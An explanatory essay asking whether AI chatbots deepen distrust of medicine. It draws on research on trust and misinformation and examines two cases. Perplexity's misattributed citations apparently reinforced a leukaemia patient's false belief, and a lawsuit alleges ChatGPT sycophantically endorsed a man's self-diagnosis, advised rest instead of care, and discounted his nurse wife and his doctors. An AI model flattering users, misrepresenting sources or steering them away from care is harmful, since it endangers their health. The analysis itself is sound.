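# Do AI chatbots deepen or ease distrust of medicine, science and government?

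## What institutional distrust is and how a chatbot could change it

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce a fitting reply to whatever a user writes. People increasingly ask chatbots about their health. KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, reported in June 2026 that 29% of US adults used AI tools for health information at least once a month, up from 17% two years earlier. Some of these people already distrust the doctors, health agencies or governments whose advice they are asking about. To tell whether the conversation deepens or eases that distrust, we need to know what distrust is and what else contributes to it.

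### Trust, distrust and warrant

Most philosophers treat trust as a special kind of reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry describes trusting someone as relying on them to be competent and willing to do something, and accepting the risk of betrayal. People merely rely on an alarm clock, because it can fail to ring but cannot betray them. Trust is also usually limited to particular matters, which Russell Hardin expresses as "A trusts B to do X". For example, a patient may trust a surgeon to operate well but doubt the surgeon's account of the risks.

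Distrust is more than a lack of trust. A newcomer who has never heard of the local hospital neither trusts nor distrusts it, and someone who leaves a busy colleague alone doesn't necessarily distrust them. The philosopher Jason D'Cruz describes distrust as a tendency to withdraw from relying on people from whom we could expect proper conduct, because we see them as malevolent, incompetent or lacking integrity. Katherine Hawley argues instead that we distrust people when we believe they have a commitment and do not rely on them to meet it. D'Cruz responds with the example of a financier who profits when borrowers default. The financier believes the borrowers have a commitment to repay and does not rely on them to do so, but seems to be betting against them rather than distrusting them.

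D'Cruz's grounds for distrust apply to organisations with little change. Institutional distrust is a settled expectation that a body such as a hospital, health agency or government is incompetent, dishonest or indifferent to one's interests. Political scientists also speak of mistrust, which is doubt that has not become settled. Surveys rarely separate the two. According to *Beyond Trust*, a study that draws on 13 surveys in 11 countries and 52 focus groups, empirical researchers on political trust almost always ask only about "trust". A low score can therefore come from a wary person who would still listen or from someone who no longer listens, and the same conversation might affect them quite differently.

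The object of distrust also varies. "My doctor brushed me off" is about a person, and "the hospital cares only about money" is about an institution. "This drug destroys the liver" is a claim, which can be true or false whoever makes it. A patient can change her mind about any of these without changing her mind about the others. Some doubt about medicine involves no distrust. *The Effects of Website Traits and Medical Skepticism on Patients’ Willingness to Follow Web-Based Medical Advice* uses "medical skepticism" to mean a general doubt that conventional care does much for people's health, and someone with this doubt may still think doctors are perfectly honest.

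Distrust of an institution can spread to people connected with it, and vice versa. Alfano and Huijts point out in *Trust and distrust in institutions and governance* that people come to trust one another by laughing together, gossiping and going through hard times together, and that a government department can do almost none of this with the public. It depends instead on its reputation and on third parties who vouch for it. If a patient trusts her family doctor and the doctor trusts a hospital, she has some reason to trust the hospital too. But if the hospital lets her down, she may begin to doubt the doctor who sent her there.

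Trust can be warranted in more than one sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes justified trust, which is rational on the evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in someone or something that really is trustworthy. Distrust is warranted when an institution's actual record or conduct justifies it. Alfano and Huijts give examples from disputes over energy projects, where authorities consulted the public only for show or released information too late to make a difference. They recommend that institutions seek as much trust as they deserve, and no more. A conversation that lowers distrust is therefore not automatically a success. An institution that deserves distrust may also be right about a particular claim, as when a hospital with a shameful record is right about a drug.

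### The psychology of health misinformation

Misinformation is false information, whatever the intention behind it. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that agrees with what one already believes, helps it persist. The bias can affect both the evidence people notice and the questions they ask. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) had 768 people rate their beliefs on six topics, including the health effects of caffeine, and then write a search term for each. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated the slant of the terms. On every topic, the slant correlated weakly with the writer's prior belief (between 0.13 and 0.24). When 713 other people picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% of them said they had worded the search to confirm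 what they believed.

The two researchers then randomly assigned participants slanted search terms, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". After googling them, participants differed in their opinions in the direction of the term, by between 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates and 1.39 for nuclear energy. In a further check, 251 people received different search terms about caffeine but all saw the same balanced results, and their beliefs did not differ. So the wording affected beliefs by determining which pages people saw. This is fairly hopeful, since most of these people had not come across the other side of the argument, rather than resisting it.

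Sometimes people do resist through motivated reasoning, in which the wish for a particular conclusion steers their thinking. Decision Science News' *When to stop information search?* recounts a decades-old experiment in which the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told participants that a paper strip would test their saliva for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Some participants heard that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, others that it would turn green if they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Those for whom green meant health waited much longer before they accepted the result. A person who feels well does have some reason to double-check a strip that signals illness, but the pattern fits the theory in Ziva Kunda's *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990). Kunda's paper adds that people tend to reach the conclusions they want only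 to the extent that they can construct seemingly reasonable justifications for them, so a patient who dreads chemotherapy needs an argument against it, which not everyone can build alone.

Correcting a false claim does not fully undo its influence either. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, and their standard experiment uses a story about a warehouse fire. Participants read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused the fire, and some later read that this was wrong. When asked what could have caused the explosions, people who read the correction still mention the liquids. According to the research summary in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, a correction usually reduces reliance on the false claim, but often not to the level of people who never read the claim. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions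 for Web-based measures* notes that the effect appears even in people who demonstrably remember the correction, so forgetting does not explain it.

In an experiment in *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, corrections removed all of the effect of false health messages that were positive, but only part of the effect of those that were negative. The corrections worked equally well on both kinds, and the difference remained because the negative messages had moved attitudes further to begin with. An accusation against a vaccine or a hospital is a negative message, so even a good rebuttal may not fully undo its effect.

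Conspiracy theories explain important events as secret plots by powerful and malevolent groups. In *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories*, Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka (2017) proposed that these theories attract people because they seem to meet psychological needs to understand the world, to feel safe and in control, and to think well of oneself and one's group. They suspected that the theories mostly fail to meet these needs, since in experiments exposure to them made people feel less in control. Exposure also lowered trust in government institutions unconnected to the theory. Distrust probably leads to conspiracy beliefs as well. The psychologist Isabel Thielmann argues that declining political trust makes people more open to them.

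The largest test of the needs view gives it only partial support. Albath, Greifeneder and colleagues (2024), in *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?*, analysed four annual surveys of 55,269 New Zealanders. The survey measured conspiracy belief with one statement, that the "official version of major world events given by authorities often hides the truth", which comes close to institutional distrust itself. People who generally felt less control over their lives agreed with it more, as did people with less sense of belonging, self-esteem or meaning. These links almost disappeared when the researchers compared each person with that person's own usual level. A drop in control preceded a slight rise in conspiracy belief a year later (a standardised effect of 0.04, where 0.03 counts as small and 0.12 as large), and the effect for belonging was 0.01. A rise in the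 sense of meaning preceded slightly more conspiracy belief, contrary to the theory. Unmet needs seem to predict who holds such beliefs much better than when a person will adopt them.

Distrust of medicine can begin with a doctor who did not listen. Researchers call it invalidation when clinicians dismiss or minimise a patient's symptoms. Many patients call it medical gaslighting, though that term implies an intent that studies have rarely tested. *Ignored, dismissed, and minimized* (2025), by Allyson Bontempo and colleagues, reviewed 151 qualitative reports on 11,307 people with conditions that are hard to diagnose, such as endometriosis, lupus and long COVID. The consequences included shame, suicidality, anxiety about health care, avoidance of it, and late diagnosis. *When doctors dismiss symptoms patients suffer lasting harm*, an account from Bontempo's university, Rutgers, adds loss of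 trust in clinicians and mentions a patient with endometriosis who refuses to see a doctor even about unrelated problems. In *Development of the COMPASS model of endometriosis*, another woman describes two hours of agony in an emergency department while a doctor insisted that nothing was physically wrong. She now refuses when her fiancé suggests the hospital, because she fears that nobody will believe her.

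In a wider review of 158 publications, *What do we know about medical invalidation and related concepts?*, Lerch and Stille (2026) found that dismissed patients lost trust in clinicians and the health system, and in some cases in government. They also came to believe more deeply in non-scientific explanations of their illness. Most of this evidence comes from interviews and one-off questionnaires, and Lerch and Stille call for studies that follow patients over time. People who already distrust doctors may well be quicker to feel dismissed. Still, the interviews show a plausible way for a bad appointment to lead to general distrust, and the patient's initial loss of trust is often warranted.

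### What is different about a chatbot

A chatbot responds to the user's own reasons, whereas a search engine returns pages that match the user's words, and a forum returns replies from strangers, sometimes days later, on whatever part of the question interests them. Someone who writes that her sister fell ill on a drug, and that the doctor surely earns money from prescribing it, gets a reply on both points. That reply might address an objection that a hospital leaflet misses. It might equally give people a reasonable-sounding justification for what they already want to believe, one they could not have constructed alone.

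Chatbots also draw on everything the user has written in the conversation, and some products store details from one conversation to the next, so an old story about a dismissive doctor can shape an answer about a new treatment. They are available at any hour, including the night before an operation, when there may be nobody else to ask. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that most people who had turned to AI for health information said they wanted quick and immediate advice.

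Finally, a chatbot seems to have no stake in whether people trust a hospital, which could matter a lot to distrustful people. Alfano and Huijts describe research in which organisations earned less trust when their arguments did not fit their presumed motives, such as when companies gave environmental reasons for a project. A hospital that insists it is honest faces the same problem. Because a chatbot seems neutral, its answers could support the hospital more credibly than the hospital's own statements, or they could strengthen the case against it. But chatbots are only partly neutral. The companies behind them want users to come back, and models tend towards sycophancy, agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy.

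### Amplification and how to recognise it

Amplification occurs when a chatbot leaves a distrustful user more distrustful, more certain or more ready to act on the distrust than they would have been without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the chatbot, so measuring distrust before and after use is not enough to show amplification. Distrust may rise during a month of chatbot use because of another bad appointment or a scandal in the news. It may also fall and still be higher than it would have been. The result also depends on what the user would have done instead, since a chatbot may look harmless compared with an angry forum but harmful compared with a conversation with a patient nurse.

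The definition contains three measures, which can vary independently. Strength is how far a person accepts a claim, or how untrustworthy the person thinks an institution is; a careful study asks about the two separately. Certainty is how sure the person is. Two patients may distrust a hospital equally, but the less certain one may reconsider after a single good appointment. *How Confidence in Prior Attitudes, Social Tag Popularity, and Source Credibility Shape Confirmation Bias*, a randomised trial with a representative German sample, treated confidence in an attitude as a separate factor. Action is what the person does, including treatment refusal, which means declining or postponing care that a clinician has recommended, and care avoidance, which means staying away before any clinician has recommended anything. The woman who would not go back to the emergency department avoided care without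 holding any false belief about medicine.

Asking users whether a chatbot changed their minds is a poor substitute for these measures. Douglas and colleagues describe an experiment in which material supporting conspiracy theories persuaded people without their noticing. The participants recalled their earlier beliefs as identical to their new ones.

Comparing users with non-users has a different flaw, the selection effect: a difference that existed before anyone opened a chatbot. Suppose that chatbot users score 60 on a 100-point scale of distrust and non-users score 45. Suppose also, though no survey could reveal it directly, that the same users would have scored 57 without the chatbot. The gap then splits in two:

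(60 − 57) + (57 − 45) = 3 + 12 = 15

The chatbot accounts for 3 points, and pre-existing differences between users and non-users account for 12. Such differences are likely in practice. One in five people who use AI for health told KFF that trouble affording or reaching care was a major reason they did so, and the share was larger among young people and those on low incomes. Being served badly by the health system may lead people both to distrust it and to turn to a chatbot.

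Ruth, an invented patient, has ached for two years, and her first doctor attributed the pain to stress. A specialist at the same hospital has now diagnosed lupus and wants her to start daily tablets on Monday. On Friday night she rates her distrust of the hospital at 6 out of 10 and is 50% sure she is right about it.

On the first path, she has no chatbot. She searches online for the drug's name and "dangers", reads frightening stories on a forum, and still goes to the appointment on Monday. On the second path, she tells a chatbot about the stress diagnosis. It agrees that the hospital has failed her and gives reasons why the specialist may be wrong too, and she cancels the appointment.

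| | Distrust of the hospital | Certainty | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, both paths | 6 out of 10 | 50% | Undecided |
| Monday, without the chatbot | 7 out of 10 | 60% | Starts the tablets |
| Monday, with the chatbot | 7 out of 10 | 90% | Postpones treatment |

Ruth's distrust would have risen by the same one point if she had used the forum instead, so the chatbot made no difference to it. But the chatbot did make her more certain, by 30 percentage points, and led her to refuse treatment she would otherwise have started. A survey that measured only trust would have missed both changes. Her complaint about the first doctor was fair in either case, and if a chatbot had talked her out of it, she would have been less distrustful but worse informed.

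## Joe Riley, who put off leukaemia treatment after consulting Perplexity

Joe Riley, a retired neuroscientist in Seattle, put off treatment for leukaemia for about a year. To explain why, he sent his doctor research he had done with Perplexity, a search engine that uses language models to write answers with links to sources. He died in December 2025. Because he was a real patient, we can see only the path he took, whereas we could see both paths for Ruth, who was invented. Most of what we know comes from his son Ben, who wrote *The role of AI in the death of my father* (2026), and from a New York Times article that also draws on an interview with the oncologist. The Star in Malaysia ran the article as *He warned about the dangers of AI*.

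### A sceptical patient

Riley earned his doctorate in 1977 and published around 50 papers, mostly on how sustained drug use affects the brain. Around 1983, an illness ended his career. It felt like flu on good days and as if his nervous system were on fire on bad ones. Specialists never found the cause. Some suspected encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, while others saw no evidence of it. He lived on disability payments for the rest of his life.

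According to The Star, these decades made Riley sceptical of the medical system. Ben describes something closer to a fear of spending time in hospitals. Neither is quite distrust of medical institutions, since nobody reports Riley calling doctors dishonest or indifferent. He liked and respected his oncologist, Eddie Marzbani of the Fred Hutch Cancer Center, who wrote to Ben after Riley's death that he would miss the banter.

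In 2024 Riley learned that he had lung cancer, kidney disease and chronic lymphocytic leukaemia (CLL). In CLL, abnormal B cells, a type of white blood cell, build up in the blood, bone marrow, lymph nodes and spleen. Many patients need no treatment at first. *Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* (Hallek, 2025) notes that in several trials, treating early CLL before it caused symptoms did not help patients live longer, so doctors watch and wait. They start treatment when the disease becomes active, with signs such as anaemia, fast-growing lymph nodes, severe fatigue or weeks of fever. Riley told his family that his treatment was not urgent, which is true for many people with CLL.

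By August 2024 Riley had chills, muscle pain and exhaustion, and Marzbani told him it was time to start treatment. The recommended drugs were venetoclax and obinutuzumab. Venetoclax blocks BCL-2, a protein that keeps cancer cells from self-destructing. Obinutuzumab is an antibody that attaches to B cells and kills them, partly by recruiting the immune system. *Treatment Sequencing in Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia in 2024* summarises a trial of the pair in 432 patients who were elderly or in poor health. After six years, an estimated 53% of those who took both drugs were alive and their disease had not progressed, compared with 22% of those who took obinutuzumab with an older chemotherapy drug.

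Riley wanted to think about the treatment. By his next appointment he was convinced that he had Richter's transformation, a rare and dangerous complication of CLL, and that the drugs would make it worse. His confidence puzzled Marzbani. According to the original New York Times article, *He Warned About the Dangers of A.I.*, Marzbani asked Riley at one appointment where the belief was coming from. Riley sent him a report generated with Perplexity. Marzbani wrote in the medical record that the window for treatment might close if Riley kept postponing.

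Ben found that note in the summer of 2025, when he looked at his father's online records. He wrote a newsletter about the limits of generative AI and had spent much of the previous year discussing its unreliability with his father. In July he asked Riley to let Marzbani talk to the family. Riley refused, and Ben shouted at him and hung up. Riley became more insistent. Ben then emailed two researchers whose work the report cited, and both replied within hours that Riley should listen to his oncologist. Ben passed this on and, by his own account, got no response.

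Several months later, as his health failed, Riley agreed to the treatment. His white blood cell count fell at once, but his pain continued. After a few infusions he felt too frail to go on and asked for a break. A police officer found him dead a week before Christmas. CLL was one of the official causes of death.

### Why the oncologist saw no sign of Richter's transformation

Richter's transformation occurs when someone with CLL develops an aggressive lymphoma, a fast-growing cancer of the lymphatic system. *Richter Transformation of Chronic Lymphocytic Leukaemia* (Marquet-Palomanes, Martin-Moro and Garcia-Vela, 2026) puts the risk at 0.5–1% a year, or 5 to 10 in every 1,000 people with CLL. Doctors suspect it when lymph nodes swell quickly and unevenly, when calcium or an enzyme called lactate dehydrogenase rises in the blood, or when a patient declines faster than the leukaemia can explain.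 Fever, night sweats and weight loss are also warning signs, and *Updates on the Treatment of Richter’s Syndrome, Including Novel Combination Approaches* adds chills.

Riley's chills gave him some reason for his suspicion, but ordinary CLL is far more common and can cause similar symptoms once it becomes active. Doctors therefore look at blood tests and scans, and confirm the diagnosis with a biopsy. Marzbani told the newspaper that Riley "really had no signs or symptoms of that", and that neither his laboratory results nor his CT scans suggested it.

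The second half of Riley's belief, that the drugs would make Richter's worse, was also close to some real findings. In early trials of venetoclax and other targeted drugs, up to 25% of patients developed Richter's. Marquet-Palomanes and colleagues think this was probably because those patients were already at high risk and had been through many earlier treatments. In a large single-institution analysis, patients who had received only targeted drugs developed Richter's at 1.2 times the rate of untreated patients, which the review counts as no added risk. Patients who had received older chemotherapy combined with antibodies developed it at 4.2 times the untreated rate. Doctors have even given venetoclax and obinutuzumab, with a third drug, to patients who already had Richter's. About 68% of them responded, although the benefit often did not last.

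Venetoclax can still be dangerous when Richter's goes unrecognised. *Tumor Lysis Syndrome Caused by Unrecognized Richter's Transformation of Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* (Chango Azanza, Calle Sarmiento and colleagues, 2020) describes a 76-year-old man who took the drug for what looked like ordinary progression of CLL. He developed tumour lysis syndrome, in which cancer cells die so fast that their contents overwhelm the body. There is no sign that Riley's report drew on this case. But a reader who found it, along with the 25% figure, could build a frightening argument against venetoclax entirely from real papers, though the argument would depend on the weak assumption that Riley had Richter's.

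### How the error survived checking

People who warn about chatbots usually advise users to check the sources, and Riley did. He knew not to rely on AI alone, and he often read the papers his tools cited to see whether they matched the answers. This makes his case more worrying than that of someone who simply believed the answers.

One of the researchers Ben contacted was David Bond, a doctor in Ohio. At first, the report looked to him like a polished scientific document. As he read on, he found that it cited studies "only peripherally related to the topic" and gave percentages that seemed to be made up. He could not recognise his own research in the report's summary of it. Bond had the advantage of knowing what his study had found. Riley had scientific training but no medical training, and the details that made Bond doubt the report probably looked to Riley like ordinary technical detail.

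*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation and what they mean to do. Riley and his son Ben mostly argued about the first. Ben warned that the report could be "riddled with hallucinations", a word people often use for invented references. Riley texted back that the evidence was "crystal clear" and attached one of the cited papers with the message "Here is the 'hallucination'." The paper was real, so Riley seemed to have won the argument. But Bond and his colleague disputed the report's account of what their research showed, which falls under the second question.

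The third question may have mattered even more. According to Ben, the report cited their study to show that someone with Richter's should not take the two drugs. Even if that summary had been accurate, Riley could not have learned from it whether he had Richter's. The evidence on that was in his own scans and blood tests, which his oncologist had already looked at.

Motivated reasoning could have made the checking even less effective. Kunda's point that people need a seemingly reasonable justification for the conclusion they want fits Riley, who dreaded hospitals and received a document with references. The Star calls him by all accounts an ideal user, but Ben writes in his essay that neurological examinations decades earlier had found exceptional verbal ability alongside trouble with fairly simple logical tasks. We can't tell whether that trouble still affected him in his seventies, and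 plenty of people without such a history would have made the same mistake.

In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, physicians in the United States and the Netherlands also said that checking references gave them a sense of security, and one used Perplexity because of its links. But a list of real papers can reassure people more than it should. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* warns that when a model attributes content to the wrong reference, it can mislead patients who try to verify that content.

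### How often cited sources support health answers

The most direct measurement comes from *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Kevin Wu and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven language models on 800 medical questions. The researchers' software, SourceCheckup, split each answer into statements and judged whether the cited sources supported them. Doctors independently checked a sample of these judgements. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not support. OpenAI's GPT-4o with web search, which could look up pages as Perplexity does, did better than most, but about 30% of its statements lacked support and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

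A model's statement may be correct even when the paper cited for it doesn't support it. But someone like Riley can tell a correct statement from an invented one only by checking the citation.

Other studies check only whether the reference is correct, which is an easier test. In *ChatGPT is an Unreliable Source of Peer-Reviewed Information*, researchers asked an early ChatGPT common patient questions about hip and knee replacement and judged just 36% of its 109 sources accurate. They hoped live internet search would help. It does make invented papers less likely, but a model can still misdescribe a real page, as the GPT-4o result shows. GPT-5, a later model, also made many errors on a specialist dental examination. In one condition of *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, about 62% of its citations to journal articles and 36% of its citations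 to books were fully correct.

A better-known audit is less useful here because it did not test Perplexity and used adversarially worded questions. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots about cancer, vaccines and other topics prone to misinformation. HealthDay (2026) reports that two experts rated 49.6% of the answers as problematic. According to Pharmacy Business' *Chatbots provide inaccurate, incomplete medical information*, the references scored 40% for completeness on average, and no chatbot gave a fully accurate reference list. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* notes that the adversarial wording may have made the problem look more common than it is in ordinary use.

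All these models are older than the best ones now available, and the newest evidence is more encouraging. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested models that were instructed to back their clinical claims with word-for-word quotations from sources. Three small models failed to do so for more than 40% of their claims, but most of the larger ones usually complied. A quotation would have helped Riley with the second question by letting him compare Bond's own words with the summary. It would have helped less with the third, because the quotation could be exact and still be about patients with Richter's.

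### Whether he would have refused anyway

Ben thinks AI probably hastened his father's decline and added to his pain, but he does not claim that Perplexity killed him. He also thinks it "possible, perhaps even likely" that without AI Riley would have found other research to support his reluctance. These views conflict if Riley would have refused treatment for just as long without Perplexity, because Perplexity would then not have hastened his decline.

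There is good evidence for the sceptical reading. Riley hesitated in August 2024, before he mentioned Richter's to Marzbani. He already feared hospitals, and he had the time and skill to search medical papers without a chatbot. Perhaps most telling, he waited several more months after the researchers replied, even though Ben had told him that three doctors independently thought the report had misled him. If the report had been holding up his decision, discrediting it should have had some effect. It may have kept influencing him, since a false claim can shape people's reasoning even after a correction (the continued influence effect), or it may never have been the real reason he waited.

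However, a general fear of medicine does not easily explain why Riley refused leukaemia treatment, because he accepted treatment for his other illnesses. He had radiation for his lung cancer promptly and, after some false starts, successful treatment for his kidneys. The leukaemia drugs may have seemed worse to him because they meant repeated infusions. But the obvious difference is that he had a specific argument against them, which, by Ben's account, he got from Perplexity. Marzbani's observation also fits this reading. Between two appointments, he saw Riley go from wanting time to think to confidently holding a very specific belief for which there was no clinical evidence.

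The order of events inside that gap is unknown, because Ben's essay does not reproduce the questions Riley typed. Riley may have asked an open question about his symptoms and received Richter's as an answer, or he may have already suspected Richter's and asked for evidence. Leung and Urminsky's search experiments suggest that the wording of his questions could have mattered a great deal. We also don't know whether Perplexity praised his reasoning or agreed with him when he pushed back, the behaviour examined in experiments on flattery.

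A Perplexity spokesperson told the newspaper that the company was "deeply saddened by Mr Riley's loss" and remained committed to improving accuracy, but neither remark confirms or disputes that the report was wrong. The AI Incident Database's *Benjamin Riley* page, part of a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, presents the whole account as an allegation.

My reading of the evidence is hardly needed to see where it points most clearly.

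Riley still liked Marzbani, and he had been sceptical of medicine for decades. After he began asking AI tools about his cancer, he developed a false belief about his own body and held it with great certainty. Perplexity probably contributed to that certainty, but it is unclear whether it also caused him to refuse treatment or only gave him a better reason for a refusal he would have made anyway. Scott Winters, who has filed a lawsuit, says ChatGPT kept him from seeking care, but he too might have gone without it anyway.

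### What the delay may have cost

Even if Perplexity caused the delay, the delay may not have caused Riley's death. He was 75 that summer and had also had lung cancer and kidney disease. The trials that support watching and waiting enrolled people without symptoms, so they do not show that his delay was safe. Everyone in the trial of venetoclax and obinutuzumab received treatment, so it does not measure the harm of delay either. After six years, an estimated 79% of patients on that combination were alive, against 69% on the older one, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

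Researchers cannot ethically assign people with active cancer to go untreated, so the best evidence comes from patients who made that choice themselves. In *Use of Alternative Medicine for Cancer and Its Impact on Survival* (2018), Skyler Johnson and colleagues examined American records of cancers diagnosed between 2004 and 2013, long before ChatGPT. They compared 281 people who had chosen alternative medicine instead of surgery, chemotherapy, radiation or hormone treatment with 560 similar patients who had conventional care. After five years, about 55% of the first group and 78% of the second were alive. Overall, the first group died at two and a half times the rate of the second.

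The study covered breast, prostate, lung and colorectal cancer that had not spread to distant parts of the body. It did not cover leukaemia. The death rate was more than five times as high for breast cancer and about twice as high for lung cancer, but there was no clear difference for prostate cancer. Prostate cancer often grows slowly, so a few years of follow-up may miss the harm. CLL is often slow too, but Riley's had already become active, so the prostate cancer result is less reassuring in his case.

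Patients who refuse treatment may differ from those who accept it in ways that matching does not remove. In this study, those who refused tended to be wealthier and to have fewer other illnesses, which should have helped them live longer, so refusing treatment may shorten survival more than the study found. Riley, by contrast, postponed treatment for about a year and then accepted it, and nobody reports that he used an alternative remedy in the meantime. The closest evidence about his own case is Marzbani's warning that the window for treatment might close, and that Riley was too weak to continue the infusions once he began them.

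## Scott Winters, who says ChatGPT kept him from seeking care

Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, nearly died in July 2025 of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that travels to the lungs, usually from a vein in the leg or pelvis, and blocks the flow of blood. He sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had persuaded him to rest in a recliner for weeks instead of seeing a doctor. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) dates the filing to 22 July 2026. Most of the details come from the complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*, which his lawyers wrote to win the case. Everything it says about his illness and his conversations, including the replies it quotes, is an allegation.

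### From general questions to a diagnosis

Winters had been healthy for most of his life. In 2022 he developed a series of health problems and went from one doctor to another, and he alleges that they largely dismissed his symptoms. He spent many hours reading medical literature online. In 2024 he was diagnosed with chronic prostatitis (inflammation of the prostate) and an overgrowth of bacteria in the small intestine. His experience resembles the medical invalidation that Lerch and Stille reviewed. He had some reason to doubt that doctors would take a new symptom seriously, although his search eventually produced an explanation.

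Winters began using ChatGPT in June 2024, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model he used throughout. He asked about geography, politics and the Bible, and sometimes for general information about his conditions. In October he asked why the top of his thigh often went numb. ChatGPT's reply seems reasonable. It listed possible causes, explained when to seek medical attention and advised him to consult a healthcare provider.

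In February 2025, Winters asked ChatGPT whether his prostate blood test results were typical of his kind of prostatitis. ChatGPT explained that they were not, asked whether the results were his own and offered to help with a treatment plan. According to the complaint, it did not advise him to discuss the results with a doctor. It then gave him a three-step plan of diet changes, supplements and relaxation. In March, it gave him a schedule of morning, midday and evening doses for two supplements.

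His lawyers plot this change on a graph of his ChatGPT use, marking the replies that referred him to a health professional. They contend that these disclaimers became rarer as his conversations grew longer, and eventually disappeared. Their own evidence fits "became rarer" better than "disappeared". In early June 2025, ChatGPT mentioned talking to a neurologist. A few days later, it said that certain drugs could help "with a skilled provider", but added that he could most likely recover without medication.

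The length of the conversations may well have contributed. *AI in Health Care* (2026), a briefing on the case by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes OpenAI's acknowledgment that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations. But Winters's questions also became more personal over these months, and OpenAI updated the model several times, so a count of disclaimers cannot establish the cause. We also don't know whether he would have followed a disclaimer, since he stayed at home when people in his church told him in June to go to the hospital.

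### Five weeks in a recliner

On the evening of 4 June 2025, Winters suddenly felt dizzy at home. He typed his blood pressure readings into ChatGPT, which replied that his vital signs were normal and that some serious causes were unlikely. Four days later he became so dizzy while preaching that he had to abandon the service. Church staff called an emergency crew, who examined him and told him his condition appeared stable.

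At home, he described the episode to ChatGPT, which advised him to "take it easy". He took leave from the church and spent most of his time in a recliner, because he felt faint when he moved around. ChatGPT endorsed this and said he was dizzy because his nervous system was recalibrating. When he asked about medication, it diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a malfunction of the nerves that control automatic functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. It added that he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend".

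On 10 June he could not walk to the bathroom, so he crawled. Lying on the floor afterwards, he sent ChatGPT a photograph showing the distance to his recliner and asked how to get back. ChatGPT described how to do it in small movements, then suggested that he recline, drink, do breathing exercises and not eat for about an hour. This may be the clearest failure in the complaint, because a man who cannot stand up needs an examination whatever the cause, and advising one did not require a difficult diagnosis.

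Later replies recommended prescription drugs, including a combination of two antidepressants. When Winters objected that ChatGPT had earlier steered him away from medication, it replied that his nervous system had needed to stabilise first. His lawyers do not say who prescribed any of these drugs or which ones he took. If a clinician prescribed them during those weeks, Winters was less cut off from medical care than the complaint suggests.

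A couple of weeks before the embolism, ChatGPT told him he was "nowhere near the count or depth" of episodes that leaves people permanently bedbound. According to the complaint, ChatGPT suggested he would need another eight to ten episodes before his condition counted as serious. Hours before the emergency, he mentioned a tender groin, and ChatGPT called it "very likely another minor piece of the long story" of his sensitive gut and pelvis, and "not something dangerous". On the morning of 13 July, he had chest pain and could hardly breathe, so he called an ambulance. Hospital staff found massive clots in both lungs.

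The hospital's notes are the most independent evidence in the complaint, because staff wrote them long before the lawsuit. One doctor did not believe that Winters had any dysautonomia and described it as "self-diagnosed from the internet". His occupational therapists recorded that he had relied on unreliable, inaccurate or incomplete information from ChatGPT. But they knew about his ChatGPT use from Winters himself, so the notes cannot confirm what ChatGPT told him.

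### How the replies discounted other people

In June, Winters wrote that people in his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital. ChatGPT replied that he was doing something "incredibly brave" that most people, "including well-meaning church members", did not understand. When he said he could not explain his illness to his wife, ChatGPT called it "invisible, complex, and misunderstood by most people – even doctors".

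After the embolism, doctors recommended a rehabilitation programme, and Winters wrote that his wife, a registered nurse, would make him go. ChatGPT called her advice "pressure" from someone exhausted and desperate, and warned that her opinion "may not be safe for your unique situation". The complaint dates this exchange to 14 July, only a day after the embolism, so the date may be a mistake.

All of these replies give Winters the same reason to ignore other people, which is that nobody else understands his illness. They contain no accusations of dishonesty, and their tone towards the church members is rather kind, but they amount to a charge of incompetence. That charge is difficult to rebut, because if his wife objects again, her objection looks like more proof that she does not understand.

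The words "even doctors" extend the charge to the whole profession. Winters had spent about two years with doctors who could not explain his symptoms, so the charge partly matched his experience, which probably made it more persuasive. But that was a reason to look for a better doctor, not to rely on a chatbot that had never examined him.

The replies about his wife and church may have done as much damage as the remark about doctors. Alfano and Huijts point out that institutions depend on third parties to vouch for them. Someone who has lost faith in hospitals may still go to one because his wife, a nurse, insists. If a chatbot gives him reasons to discount her, he may stay away even if it never criticises hospitals.

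Meetali Jain, one of his lawyers, described the chatbot to the New York Times as a "wedge" between users and the people around them, a remark quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*. A less sinister explanation is that Winters complained of feeling misunderstood and ChatGPT agreed with him, as a sympathetic friend might, which could have had the same effect on him. But a friend would probably have become alarmed at some point during the five weeks.

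### Memory and religious language

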